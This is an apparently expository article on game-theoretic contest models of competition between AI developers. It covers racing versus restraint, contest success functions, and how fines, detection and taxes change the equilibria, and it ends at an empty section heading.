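# Contest models with relative payoffs and restraint between AI developers

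## Contests, shares and the prisoner's dilemma

In economics and game theory, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend resources such as money, labour or computing power to win a prize or a larger share of one. Economists have modelled lobbying, advertising, lawsuits, patent races, sports and wars this way. In each case, a rival that increases its effort improves its own prospects and worsens everyone else's. If all the rivals double their efforts, their prospects may stay the same even though each has spent more.

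Companies that build the most capable AI systems are rivals of this sort. Researchers use contest models of AI development to study why each company might go at full speed even if all of them would be better off going slower, and what would have to change for them to slow down. The answer depends on how the developers rank the possible outcomes, which in turn depends on how a lead in capability becomes money or power.

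### Four games between two developers

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to them, and payoffs. The players here are AI developers. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, after subtracting that player's costs. In the simplest games, two developers each choose either to race, which means developing at full speed, or to restrain, which means holding back for safety. Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.

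A player's best reply is the choice that earns it the most, given what the rival does. A choice that is best whatever the rival does is a dominant strategy, and a player who has one doesn't need to guess what the rival will do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone is playing a best reply to everyone else, so nobody gains by changing their choice alone. This makes the equilibrium stable, but not necessarily good for the players.

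When two developers each choose whether to race or hold back, there are four possible outcomes. A developer can race alone, hold back alone, race along with its rival, or hold back along with its rival. How the two developers rank these outcomes determines which game they are in.

| Game | One developer's ranking, best outcome first | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Nash equilibria (without randomising) |
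|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone, both restrain, both race, restrain alone | race | race | both race |
| Deadlock | race alone, both race, both restrain, restrain alone | race | race | both race |
| Stag hunt (or trust dilemma) | both restrain, race alone, both race, restrain alone | restrain | race | both restrain; both race |
| Chicken | race alone, both restrain, restrain alone, both race | race | restrain | one races and the other restrains |

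In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the dominant strategy for each developer. If the rival holds back, racing alone beats mutual restraint, and if the rival races, racing too beats falling behind. Both therefore race and get their third-best outcome, although mutual restraint would have given both their second-best. A binding agreement to hold back would leave both better off.

Deadlock swaps the two middle outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, so each developer prefers both racing to both restraining. Both still race, but neither would sign an agreement to restrain, even if somebody else enforced it for free. An observer who sees two companies race therefore can't tell which of these two games they are in. They could even be in a stag hunt, where both would restrain if each trusted the other to do so, and they race because they lack that trust. In Chicken, the worst outcome is that both race,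 and each developer wants to commit to racing first so that the other has to give way.

### From effort to success

The table takes the rankings as given, whereas a contest model derives them from effort, the cost of effort and the size of the prize. This requires a contest success function, a rule that turns all rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning or share of the prize. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) compares it to a production function, the economist's rule for turning inputs into output, except that in a contest the players' inputs work against each other.

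The best-known contest success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who was studying rent seeking: spending money to obtain a favour, such as a monopoly, instead of producing anything. His paper of 1980, reprinted as *Efficient Rent Seeking* (2001), disputed the common assumption that rivals' spending always eats up the whole value of the favour. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, restate his set-up. Two players bid for a political favour whose value both know. Each pays its own bid whether it wins or loses, and a higher bid improves a player's chance without guaranteeing anything. Written for any number of players, Tullock's rule is

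$$p_i = \frac{x_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j x_j^{\,r}}$$

where $x_i$ is player $i$'s effort, $p_i$ is its success, and the sum runs over all players. (If nobody makes any effort, the usual convention is an equal split.) This is the ratio form, because only the ratios between efforts matter: 2 against 1 gives the same result as 200 against 100.

With $r = 1$, the formula describes a raffle. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) explains Tullock's arithmetic with an example in which Alan buys A tickets and Bob buys B, so Alan's chance of winning is A/(A + B). A payoff proportional to that fraction is a share-of-total payoff.

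The exponent $r$ measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning or the share won. (Other authors write it as $R$, $m$ or $\mu$.) Suppose that a developer that races has capability 2 and one that restrains has capability 1. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and estimate nothing about any real company. With $r = 1$, a developer that races against a restrained rival gets 2/(2 + 1), or 67 percent. With $r = 3$, the capabilities enter as cubes, and it gets 8/(8 + 1), or 89 percent. A narrower lead of 10 percent behaves like this:

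| Decisiveness $r$ | Leader's success with a 10 percent lead | Leader's success with a 2-to-1 lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 3 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |

As $r$ falls towards zero, the outcome approaches a lottery in which effort makes no difference; as $r$ grows without limit, the highest effort takes everything, however small its lead. Jia and colleagues review a derivation that explains why. In it, each rival's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the best performance wins. Given a particular distribution of shocks, the ratio form follows, and a low $r$ means that luck outweighs effort. If two equal rivals can choose any level of effort and $r$ is above 2, there is no equilibrium in which both choose the same fixed level. Baye and colleagues show that in the symmetric equilibrium they choose at random. When the only options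 are race and restrain, a high $r$ alone doesn't cause this problem.

### Ratios or differences

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the ratio form had a serious flaw. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out that it rules out peace as an equilibrium, where peace means that neither side makes any effort. If both efforts are zero and the prize is split equally, either side can raise its success from 50 to 100 percent by spending a single cent, because its effort is then infinitely larger than its rival's in proportion. One side will therefore always have a reason to spend it. Yet two-sided peace does sometimes happen, and so does one-sided surrender, which the ratio form also rules out.

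Hirshleifer's alternative makes success depend on the difference between efforts:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{k x_i}}{\sum_j e^{k x_j}}, \qquad \text{which for two players is} \qquad p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(x_2 - x_1)}}$$

Jia and colleagues call this the logit form, but Hirshleifer used "logit" for a wider family and called this member the difference or logistic form. The constant $k$ sets how decisive a lead of a given size is, much as $r$ does in the ratio form. With $k = 1$, the leader gets 73 percent whether the efforts are 2 against 1 or 101 against 100, because the lead is one unit in both cases. Under the ratio form with $r = 1$, efforts of 101 against 100 give the leader only 50.2 percent.

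Under the logit form, a player who makes no effort still keeps something, which allows peace to survive. In Hirshleifer's example the prize is 100 and $k$ is 0.04. Starting from peace, a player's first unit of effort raises their chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 1, and costs 1. Later units raise it by less, so neither player gains by making an effort, and each keeps a profit of 50. Surrender can also be stable. If one player values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still gets 6.7 percent of the prize.

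The two forms also differ in when an extra unit of effort is worth most. Under the logit form, this is always when the two sides are tied. Hirshleifer had battles in mind, where a force gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. Under the ratio form, extra effort is worth most before a side draws level. At $r = 3$, for example, this happens when the trailing side's effort is about 79 percent of its rival's.

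It would be easy to read too much into Hirshleifer's result about peace. A developer that restrains hasn't shut down. It still has a capability of 1 in the example above, not 0, so the jump from half to everything doesn't arise, and the ratio form doesn't exclude mutual restraint for that reason. (It may exclude it for others.)

The two forms are also closer than their formulas suggest. As Jia and colleagues note, taking logarithms of effort turns each into the other. If success depends on the difference in capability, and capability grows with the logarithm of computing power, then the same contest is a ratio contest in computing power. Which form fits AI therefore depends on what one measures as effort.

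### What the formulas assume

Both forms began as guesses, and others had used similar formulas earlier; Jia and colleagues trace the ratio form to a 1958 model of advertising. In 1996 Stergios Skaperdas started instead from properties, or axioms, that a contest success function ought to have, and worked out which functions have them. The players' chances of winning must lie between zero and one and add up to one. More effort must raise a player's own chance and lower everyone else's. If two players swap efforts, their chances must swap too. And the contest between any two players must depend only on those two players' efforts.

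These requirements lead to functions that divide each player's effort, after some increasing transformation, by the sum of everyone's transformed efforts. One further condition determines the specific formula, which is the ratio form if multiplying all efforts by the same number changes nothing, or the logit form if adding the same amount to all efforts changes nothing.

The condition about third players is the most worrying one for AI. With efforts of 2, 1 and 1 and $r = 1$, the chances of winning are 50, 25 and 25 percent, so the first developer is twice as likely to win as the second, just as it was without the third. If the third developer sells a near copy of the second's product, it would probably take customers mainly from the second, but no function that satisfies the axiom can reproduce that. The requirement that names don't matter also looks doubtful when one company already has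 the customers, but this is easy to fix by giving each player's effort its own weight. If one developer's effort counts one and a half times as much as its rival's, equal efforts give it a 60 percent chance of winning.

Jia and colleagues suspect that the ratio form is popular because it is convenient to work with, which is not evidence that it describes real contests. They report a better argument for using it in research races, from 2003 work by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe on firms that run separate research trials, where the firm with the best resulting idea wins. If every trial is an equally good draw from the same pool of possible ideas, a firm with twice as many trials is twice as likely to hold the best one, which is the ratio form with $r = 1$. The argument depends on the trials being separate draws. If one discovery makes the next one easier, a lead may well matter more than this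 form implies.

### A chance or a share

The output of a contest success function can be read in two ways. A success of 67 percent can mean a 67 percent chance of winning the whole prize, with nothing for the loser, or a guaranteed 67 percent share of a divided prize. Hirshleifer allows both readings and calculates profit the same way for each, as the value of the prize times the player's success, minus the cost of the player's effort.

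The same formula can describe a player's chance of winning the whole prize or a certain share of it, as long as players are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average result. If the prize is worth 1, a two-thirds chance of winning it and a certain two-thirds share are both worth about 0.67. The cost of effort is also the same in both cases, so every comparison between racing and restraint gives the same result.

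The two readings differ for players who care about risk. A company with debts to service might much prefer the certain share, while founders who regard second place as worthless might prefer the gamble. Baye and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment with Tullock's game in which risk aversion could explain why people's spending departed from the risk-neutral prediction.

### Effort and prize for AI developers

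In AI development, the most natural measure of effort is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses for research on stronger models. Researchers' time or total spending would also work. The share reading fits a prize that rivals divide, such as market share or revenue, while the chance reading better fits a strategic advantage that only one company or country can hold.

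In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan combines several of these choices in one model. Three developers each choose what share of their compute to devote to capability research. A logit contest allocates the prize, commercial leadership, according to when each developer reaches an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research effort therefore affects the allocation only by changing those dates. A developer that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent arrives after about 22 months instead of 18, so a two-to-one lead in research effort amounts to a lead of about four months. Gan does not measure how decisive a four-month lead would be. He sets the sensitivity of the contest at the value that makes racing developers put half their compute into research.

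In such models, "better off" refers to the developers. Gan's benchmark for coordination includes the developers' potential gains and losses but excludes benefits to customers and harm to everyone else. A game can be a prisoner's dilemma for the companies while the public has different reasons to want them to move faster or slower.

In all the contests above, a developer's profit depends on its capability relative to its rivals', so even a developer that cares only about its own profit will try to get ahead. By contrast, a developer with a relative payoff counts its rival's gain as a loss to itself, and would give up some of its own profit to make the rival do worse.

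## How a payoff measured as a share makes racing the dominant choice

Suppose two developers care only about their own profit and divide a prize worth 1, such as a market, in proportion to their capability. As before, each has capability 1 if it restrains and 2 if it races, and decisiveness is 1. These numbers and the costs below are illustrative.

If both show restraint, each gets 1/(1 + 1), or half the prize. If both race, each gets 2/(2 + 2), which is also half. If only one races, it gets 2/3 and its rival gets 1/3.

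A developer can therefore raise its share by racing, from 1/2 to 2/3 if its rival shows restraint and from 1/3 to 1/2 if its rival races. The gain is 1/6 in both cases, and the model so far includes no downside to racing, so racing is the dominant strategy.

The gains from getting ahead and from not falling behind are equal because the shares add up to one, so a lone racer's share exceeds half by exactly as much as its restrained rival's falls short. Klunover and Morgan (2018), in *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, derive a general version of this for two identical, risk-neutral players. When the players can choose between only two levels of effort, one level is always at least weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than the other, whatever the rival does. The algebra relies only on the shares adding up to one and equal efforts splitting the prize equally,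 so it works at any decisiveness. At $r = 3$, a lone racer gets 8/9 of the prize, and the gain from racing is 0.39 instead of 0.17.

### What racing has to cost

If both developers race, each gets half the prize, just as they would if both restrained. Racing moves part of the prize from one developer to the other and destroys none of it. The game isn't yet a prisoner's dilemma, because neither developer would gain from an agreement to restrain. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulates a population with the same distinction between creating wealth and merely redistributing what others have produced. Its cooperators create wealth when they meet, while its fighters enter Tullock contests in which the winner takes the loser's stake.

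Now suppose that racing costs a developer 0.10 more than restraint does, perhaps because it needs more computing power. Each cell gives the developer's payoff first and its rival's second:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.333, 0.567 |
| **Developer races** | 0.567, 0.333 | 0.40, 0.40 |

Racing is still dominant, because a developer that races gets 0.567 instead of 0.50 if its rival holds back, and 0.40 instead of 0.333 if its rival races. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gets 0.40 when both race and would get 0.50 if neither did. A developer that races takes 0.167 from its rival and spends 0.10 to do so, for a net gain of 0.067. When both race, the transfers cancel out and each developer loses the 0.10 it spent.

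The dilemma exists only if racing costs more than 0 and less than 1/6. At a cost of zero, mutual racing is as good as mutual restraint. Above 1/6, racing costs more than the extra share is worth, so restraint becomes dominant. Between 0 and 1/6, a higher cost makes the outcome worse for both developers without changing what they do. At 0.15, for example, each developer gains only 0.017 by racing instead of showing restraint, but when both race, they lose a combined 0.30 compared with mutual restraint.

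The upper limit is a sixth of the prize, so a cost that would deter racing for a small prize may not deter it for a large one. The limit also depends on decisiveness, and at $r = 3$ it rises from 0.17 to 0.39 of the prize. If racing cost less than restraint, both developers would prefer mutual racing, and the game would be Deadlock.

This assumes the developers are equally strong. Suppose instead that one developer's capability counts one and a half times as much as the other's. Racing then raises the stronger developer's share by 0.15 against a restrained rival and 0.17 against a racing one. It raises the weaker developer's share by 0.17 against a restrained rival and 0.15 against a racing one. If racing costs 0.10, both race whatever the other does. If it costs 0.16, neither has a dominant strategy. The stronger developer wants to match the weaker one's choice and the weaker one wants to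 do the opposite of the stronger, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

### When developers can choose any level of effort

Real developers have more than two speeds. Suppose each can choose any effort $x$, which costs 1 per unit, and the prize is worth $V$. With decisiveness still at 1, the first developer's profit is

$$\pi_1 = V\,\frac{x_1}{x_1 + x_2} - x_1$$

One more small unit of effort costs 1 and raises the developer's winnings by $V x_2/(x_1 + x_2)^2$. If that is more than 1, the developer should add effort, and if it is less, the developer should cut back. Its best reply is therefore the effort at which

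$$\frac{V x_2}{(x_1 + x_2)^2} = 1$$

Two identical developers choose the same effort $x$ in equilibrium. The left side then becomes $V/(4x)$, so $x = V/4$. Each developer wins half the prize, worth $V/2$, and spends $V/4$, which leaves a profit of $V/4$. Together they spend half the prize's value.

With $n$ developers, the rivals' combined effort is $(n-1)x$ and everyone's is $nx$, so the condition becomes

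$$\frac{V (n-1) x}{(n x)^2} = 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

Multiplying by $n$ gives total spending of $(n-1)V/n$. Economists call the fraction of the prize that the rivals spend, here $(n-1)/n$, the rate of rent dissipation.

| Developers | Effort of each | Part of the prize spent | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 V | 50% | 0.25 V |
| 3 | 0.22 V | 67% | 0.11 V |
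| 5 | 0.16 V | 80% | 0.04 V |
| 10 | 0.09 V | 90% | 0.01 V |

As the number of rivals grows, each developer spends less but total spending rises. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) extends the profit calculation to other levels of decisiveness $r$. Each player's profit is $V\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{r(n-1)}{n^2}\right)$, as long as this is positive. At $r = 1.5$, two players together spend three quarters of the prize. From $r = 2$ upwards, players spend all of it on average, however many there are. Tullock's objection to the idea that rivals always use up the whole prize therefore holds only for contests in which luck matters enough.

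In the table, the fraction spent doesn't depend on $V$, so a prize ten times as large attracts ten times the spending. This result comes from the formula and isn't true of contests in general. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes contests with random noise in which the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. In those contests, the fraction spent grows with the prize, and if the prize is large enough, the cost of competing exceeds the prize's value. All these calculations also keep the prize fixed, but if greater capability made the whole market larger, some of the spending would pay for itself.

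The developers would still gain from an agreement to spend less. If each spent $V/8$ instead of $V/4$, they would still split the prize equally, and each would keep $0.375V$ instead of $0.25V$. But if only one developer kept to the agreement, the other could raise its effort to about $0.23V$ and keep about $0.42V$. This is the same conflict as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that no single level of effort is dominant. Solving the condition for the first developer's effort gives its best reply, for any rival effort up to $V$:

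$$x_1 = \sqrt{V x_2} - x_2$$

With a prize of 1, it looks like this:

| Rival's effort | Best reply |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

When a rival makes very little effort, a developer can capture most of the prize with a small effort, and more would be wasteful. The developer's best level of effort rises with the rival's until the two are equal. Beyond that point, each extra unit of effort adds too little to the developer's share, so its best level falls as the rival's rises. Klunover and Morgan credit this result, in a more general form, to a 2005 paper by Huseyin Yildirim. So a developer that cares only about its own profit does better to slow down when a rival speeds up, if it is already far enough behind.

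### Cheap effort and coarse choices

Racing was dominant when there were only two choices because capability costs so little relative to the prize that each developer would exceed the maximum of 2 if it could. In the running example, the second unit of capability costs 0.10. If developers could buy any amount at that price, each would choose 2.5 units in equilibrium. The best reply would be 2.16 to a rival with capability 1 and 2.47 to a rival with capability 2. Both are above the maximum, so a developer chooses 2 in either case, and it would do the same if it could choose any level between 1 and 2.

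At a price of 0.15, developers who can choose any level between 1 and 2 settle at 1.67. Their best replies range from 1.58 to 1.67 depending on what the rival does, so no level is dominant. If they can choose only 1 or 2, racing is dominant again, because 0.15 is less than 1/6. In this case, racing is dominant only because the levels in between are excluded. Below a price of 1/9, that explanation no longer applies, and full speed is dominant even when the developers can choose any level from 1 to 2.

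Klunover and Morgan prove that when two identical players can choose only certain levels of spending, in equilibrium each picks one of the two available levels closest to, and on either side of, the level they would choose without the restriction. But these two levels may be far apart, and a small change in the options can then have a large effect. In one example, each player must spend either nothing or at least a set minimum. If the minimum is slightly more than half the prize, neither player spends anything, but if it is slightly less than half, both spend the minimum, and their combined spending is almost as much as the prize is worth.

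The proof requires the players to value the prize equally. Klunover and Morgan give an example in which the prize is worth 1 to one player and 2 to the other, and each must choose an effort of 1/9, 1/5 or 2/3. For every pair of fixed choices, at least one player would gain by switching.

Whether full speed is dominant for an AI developer therefore depends on details that the terms "race" and "restrain" leave out, such as whether the developer can slow down by degrees. A company can cut its research budget by 5 percent, so that choice is close to continuous, but whether to release a finished model this month is closer to a yes-or-no choice.

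### The AI race model of Han and colleagues

The AI race model that researchers have used in recent experiments also has two choices and a payoff measured as a share, but it places the cost on restraint. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race of many rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and bears a cost $c$, because precautions take time and effort. An unsafe developer moves at a speed $s$ greater than 1 and avoids this cost. The two developers split a benefit $b$ in proportion to their speeds. This benefit comes from the AI products they sell along the way, and a much larger prize comes at the end of the race.

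The payoffs for a single round appear in their simplest form in a later paper by the same four researchers, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020). Each cell gives the payoff of the developer on the left:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | $\frac{b}{2} - c$ | $\frac{b}{s+1} - c$ |
| **Unsafe** | $\frac{sb}{s+1}$ | $\frac{b}{2}$ |

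With $b = 1$ and $s = 2$, the shares are those of the running example: a half each if both choose alike, and two thirds against one third if they don't. Switching from safe to unsafe gains a developer the same amount whatever its rival does:

$$\frac{b(s-1)}{2(s+1)} + c$$

The first term is the larger share of the benefit, and the second is the safety cost the developer avoids. Both are positive, so unsafe development is dominant. Two unsafe developers get $b/2$ each and two safe ones get $b/2 - c$ each, so both developers prefer mutual racing to mutual safety. The round is therefore a Deadlock for any positive safety cost and any speed advantage.

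Two experiments in 2026 still used this payoff rule, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) with human participants and *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) with language models. Both set $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$. A lone unsafe company then earns 2.4 in a round, two unsafe companies earn 2 each, two safe ones earn 1 each, and a lone safe one earns 0.6. Choosing the unsafe option gains a company 1.4, of which only 0.4 comes from a larger share of the benefit. The other 1.0 is the saved safety cost, which a company would gain even if it had no rival. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a single round is a Deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma.

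The round would become a prisoner's dilemma if an extra loss from racing made mutual racing worse than mutual safety but left each company tempted to race. For example, if unsafe development also used up computing power worth 1.2, the payoffs would be 1.2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual safety, 0.8 for mutual racing and 0.6 for staying safe alone. Any extra loss between 1 and 1.4 has this effect.

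The running example and the model of Han and colleagues therefore differ only in the net cost of racing, which is what a developer spends on going faster minus what it saves by skipping precautions. The game is Deadlock if the net cost is negative, and a prisoner's dilemma if it is positive but smaller than the value of the extra share. Whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on their costs, unless some other harm from mutual racing, such as a risk of disaster, makes it worse for them than mutual restraint.

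### What happens if monitors can expose unsafe developers

The original 2019 version has another ingredient that can make mutual racing worse. With probability $p$, monitors expose an unsafe developer in a given round, nobody uses its products, and it earns nothing from that round. If its rival escapes exposure, or was safe all along, the rival gets the whole benefit. Two unsafe developers then earn an average of $(1 - p^2)\,b/2$ each, since one developer's loss is often the other's gain. The full set of payoffs is:

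| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | $\frac{b}{2} - c$ | $(1-p)\frac{b}{s+1} + pb - c$ |
| **Unsafe** | $(1-p)\frac{sb}{s+1}$ | $(1-p^2)\frac{b}{2}$ |

Mutual safety beats mutual racing once the probability of exposure, $p$, exceeds $\sqrt{2c/b}$, which is 71 percent with the numbers from the 2026 experiments. But racing stops being dominant above 43 percent, because a company with an unsafe rival then does better to stay safe and wait to collect the whole market. So with these numbers, no probability of exposure makes the round a prisoner's dilemma.

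The race can become a prisoner's dilemma if the cost of safety, $c$, is low enough. It must be less than $b(s-1)^2/(8s^2)$, which is about 0.06 when $b = 4$ and $s = 1.5$. However fast unsafe development is, $c$ must be below $b/8$. Suppose $b = 4$, $c = 0.1$, unsafe developers are four times as fast ($s = 4$), and monitors expose them 30 percent of the time. A lone unsafe developer then averages 2.24, two safe ones 1.90 each, two unsafe ones 1.82 each, and a lone safe one 1.66. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do slightly better if both are safe than if both race.

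A later version of the table, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), gives $(1-p)\,b/2$ as the payoff when both developers are unsafe, although the paper's text derives $(1-p^2)\,b/2$. The table's formula would be correct if monitors always exposed both developers or neither, an assumption Han and colleagues make in their version for more than two developers.

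### From one round to the whole race

The payoffs of a single round are a small part of the stakes in the 2026 experiments. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company that has made the most progress by the end wins a prize of 100, which is split if the companies tie. The benefit in each round is divided in proportion to speed, but the final contest is fully decisive, so a lead of half a step wins the whole prize.

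If both companies are always safe, each earns 59 on average, with 9 from the rounds and 50 from the final prize. If both are always unsafe, each earns 68 before accounting for risk. But an unsafe company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that mutual safety is worth more than mutual racing once the risk of a setback exceeds about 13 percent for companies that are always unsafe. If each company had to choose once for the whole race, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma for risks between about 13 and 51 percent, even though each round on its own is a Deadlock.

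With more than two companies, each gets a smaller share of the benefit from a round. Pham and colleagues keep $b$ at 4 and $c$ at 1 for races with up to five companies. If all are safe, each earns 0.33 per round in a race of three and nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.20 in a race of five. If all are unsafe, each earns 1.33, 1 and 0.80 respectively. Unsafe development remains dominant in every round, but adding companies turns mutual safety from a modest profit into a loss. If players behave differently in larger groups, they may be reacting to these lower payoffs as well as to the number of rivals.

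## How fines and retaliation change the equilibrium

In the running example, a developer gains 0.067 by racing, after subtracting the extra cost of 0.10, whatever its rival does. If the fine for racing is less than 0.067, both developers still race and earn less. A larger fine can remove the incentive to race, but the outcome also depends on who has to pay it and when.

### The same fine in three places

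Suppose the fine $F$ is 0.20, again an invented number. The fine could apply to every developer that races, only to a developer that races alone, or to both developers only when both race. The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Every racer pays: rival restrains | Every racer pays: rival races | Only a lone racer pays: rival restrains | Only a lone racer pays: rival races | Racers pay only if both race: rival restrains | Racers pay only if both race: rival races |
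|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.333, 0.367 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.333, 0.367 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.333, 0.567 |
| **Developer races** | 0.367, 0.333 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.367, 0.333 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.567, 0.333 | 0.20, 0.20 |

If every developer that races pays the fine, restraint is the dominant strategy. It earns 0.50 against a restrained rival, compared with 0.367 for racing, and 0.333 against a racing rival, compared with 0.20 for racing. In equilibrium, no developer races, so none pays the fine and each earns 0.50.

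If a developer is fined only when it races alone, the game is a stag hunt, because a developer whose rival races can race too without paying. If a developer thinks its rival will restrain with probability $q$, racing gains it 0.067 but brings an expected fine of $qF$, so it restrains if $q$ is above $0.067/F$. With a fine of 0.10, it must be at least 67 percent sure that its rival will restrain, and with a fine of 0.20, only 33 percent. A developer needs less confidence in its rival when the fine is larger, but no fine of this kind removes the equilibrium in which both race.

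If the developers pay only when both race, the game is Chicken. (A government that tolerated one fast developer but stepped in once the whole industry was racing would create this game, as would a disaster that became likely only when both raced.) Besides the two equilibria in which only one developer races, there is a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. If the rival races with probability $q$, racing gains a developer 0.067 and costs it $qF$ on average, so it is indifferent when

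$$q = \frac{0.067}{F}$$

With a fine of $F = 0.20$, each developer races a third of the time, and both race a ninth of the time. Each gets an average payoff of 0.444, which is more than the 0.40 they get when both race without a fine but less than the 0.50 they get when both show restraint.

A fine set as a percentage of revenue takes more from a lone racer, whose revenue is 0.667, than from each of two racers, whose revenue is 0.50. At 12 percent, a lone racer pays 0.08 and each of two racers pays 0.06. Only the lone racer's fine exceeds the gain from racing, so the game is a stag hunt. Racing is still dominant below 10 percent, and restraint is dominant above 13.3 percent.

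The range of penalties that produces a stag hunt is much wider if the winner takes nearly everything. In the race that Fernández Domingos and Han used, a regulator that confiscated an unsafe winner's earnings with some probability would create the same incentives as the risk of a setback. Without confiscation or a setback, a company that is always unsafe earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, while a safe company with an unsafe rival earns only 5.4. If each company must be either always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety becomes an equilibrium once the probability of losing everything reaches 51.5 percent, but mutual racing also remains an equilibrium until that probability reaches 92.1 percent. The upper threshold is high because a one-in-ten chance of keeping 68 is worth 6.8 on average, which is still more than the 5.4 a company earns by being safe against an unsafe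 rival.

### The chance of getting caught

If a regulator catches a racing developer with probability $p$ and fines it $F$, the expected fine is $pF$, so a risk-neutral developer restrains only if $F$ is above $0.067/p$. At $p = 0.25$, the fine has to exceed 0.267 of the prize, four times as much as with certain detection. At $p = 0.10$, it has to exceed 0.667, which is more than a lone racer earns. If the regulator can take at most 0.40, which is what each developer earns when both race, it has to catch at least 17 percent of violations.

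The relevant detection probability is the lowest among the available routes, because a developer that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes this point about inspection regimes made up of several checks. If inspectors would find a secret data centre 90 percent of the time but would notice forbidden work in a declared one only 25 percent of the time, the fine has to exceed 0.267 to deter both, compared with 0.074 for the secret data centre alone. This calculation leaves out developers that spread small violations over several routes, which could make them easier or harder to catch.

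A fine fixed in money also deters less as the prize grows. If the prize is worth $V$ and racing still costs an extra 0.10, a developer gains $V/6 - 0.10$ from racing, before any fine. A fine of 0.20 is enough to deter racing when $V$ is 1, but not once $V$ exceeds 1.8. At $V = 10$, the gain before the fine is 1.57. If the cost of racing grew in proportion to the prize, the same fine would be enough until $V = 3$. With certain detection, a fine of one sixth of the prize would be enough at any $V$.

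### Taxing effort instead

When developers can choose any level of effort, a government could tax each unit of it, for example each hour of computing time spent on training. With decisiveness at 1, a tax of $t$ raises the cost of each unit from 1 to $1+t$, so the condition for a developer's best reply becomes

$$\frac{V x_2}{(x_1 + x_2)^2} = 1 + t$$

The equilibrium effort of two identical developers therefore falls from $V/4$ to

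$$x = \frac{V}{4(1+t)}$$

Even a tax of 1 percent lowers effort by about 1 percent, and no tax lowers it to zero. In the game with only two choices, the tax has no effect until it raises the cost of racing from 0.10 to 0.167, at which point both developers stop racing.

| Tax rate | Effort of each developer, if free to choose any level | Outcome if they can only race or restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 V | both race |
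| 50% | 0.17 V | both race |
| 70% | 0.15 V | both restrain |
| 100% | 0.125 V | both restrain |

The decline is smooth only if developers are not already at a limit. In the running example, developers that can choose any level between 1 and 2 would each buy 2.5 units if they could, so a tax below 25 percent has no effect. Above that, capability falls gradually, reaching 1 at a tax of 150 percent. For the same reason, developers that already use every chip they can get may not respond to a small tax.

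The tax leaves the developers' profits unchanged in this model. Each still spends $V/4$ in total and keeps $V/4$, but part of the spending now goes to the government. At a tax of 100 percent, each developer pays $V/8$ in tax. If the government returned it, each would keep $0.375V$, as much as if they had agreed to halve their effort. The refund must not depend on how much the developer itself paid, or it would cancel part of the tax. Giving each developer the tax its rival paid would avoid this.

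### Penalties for neglecting safety

A regulator may find it easier to penalise a developer for neglecting safety than for going too fast. But developers may respond to a safety rule by speeding up. In Gan's illustrative model of three competing developers, a rule that raises the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent leads them to raise the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most the rule allows. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 54 percent. The model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up, because it leaves out revenue from customers, so developers lose nothing by diverting all the computing power that serves those customers.

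*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies that develop an AI system in stages, and finds that a low minimum standard can lead to less safety than no standard. Other standards leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do what the standard requires. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition among the companies that use a developer's model, and bargaining over its price. Minimum standards then always raise spending on safety, but strict ones reduce profits and might drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic output and bad advice, not catastrophes.

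### Sanctions and rewards in the models of Han and colleagues

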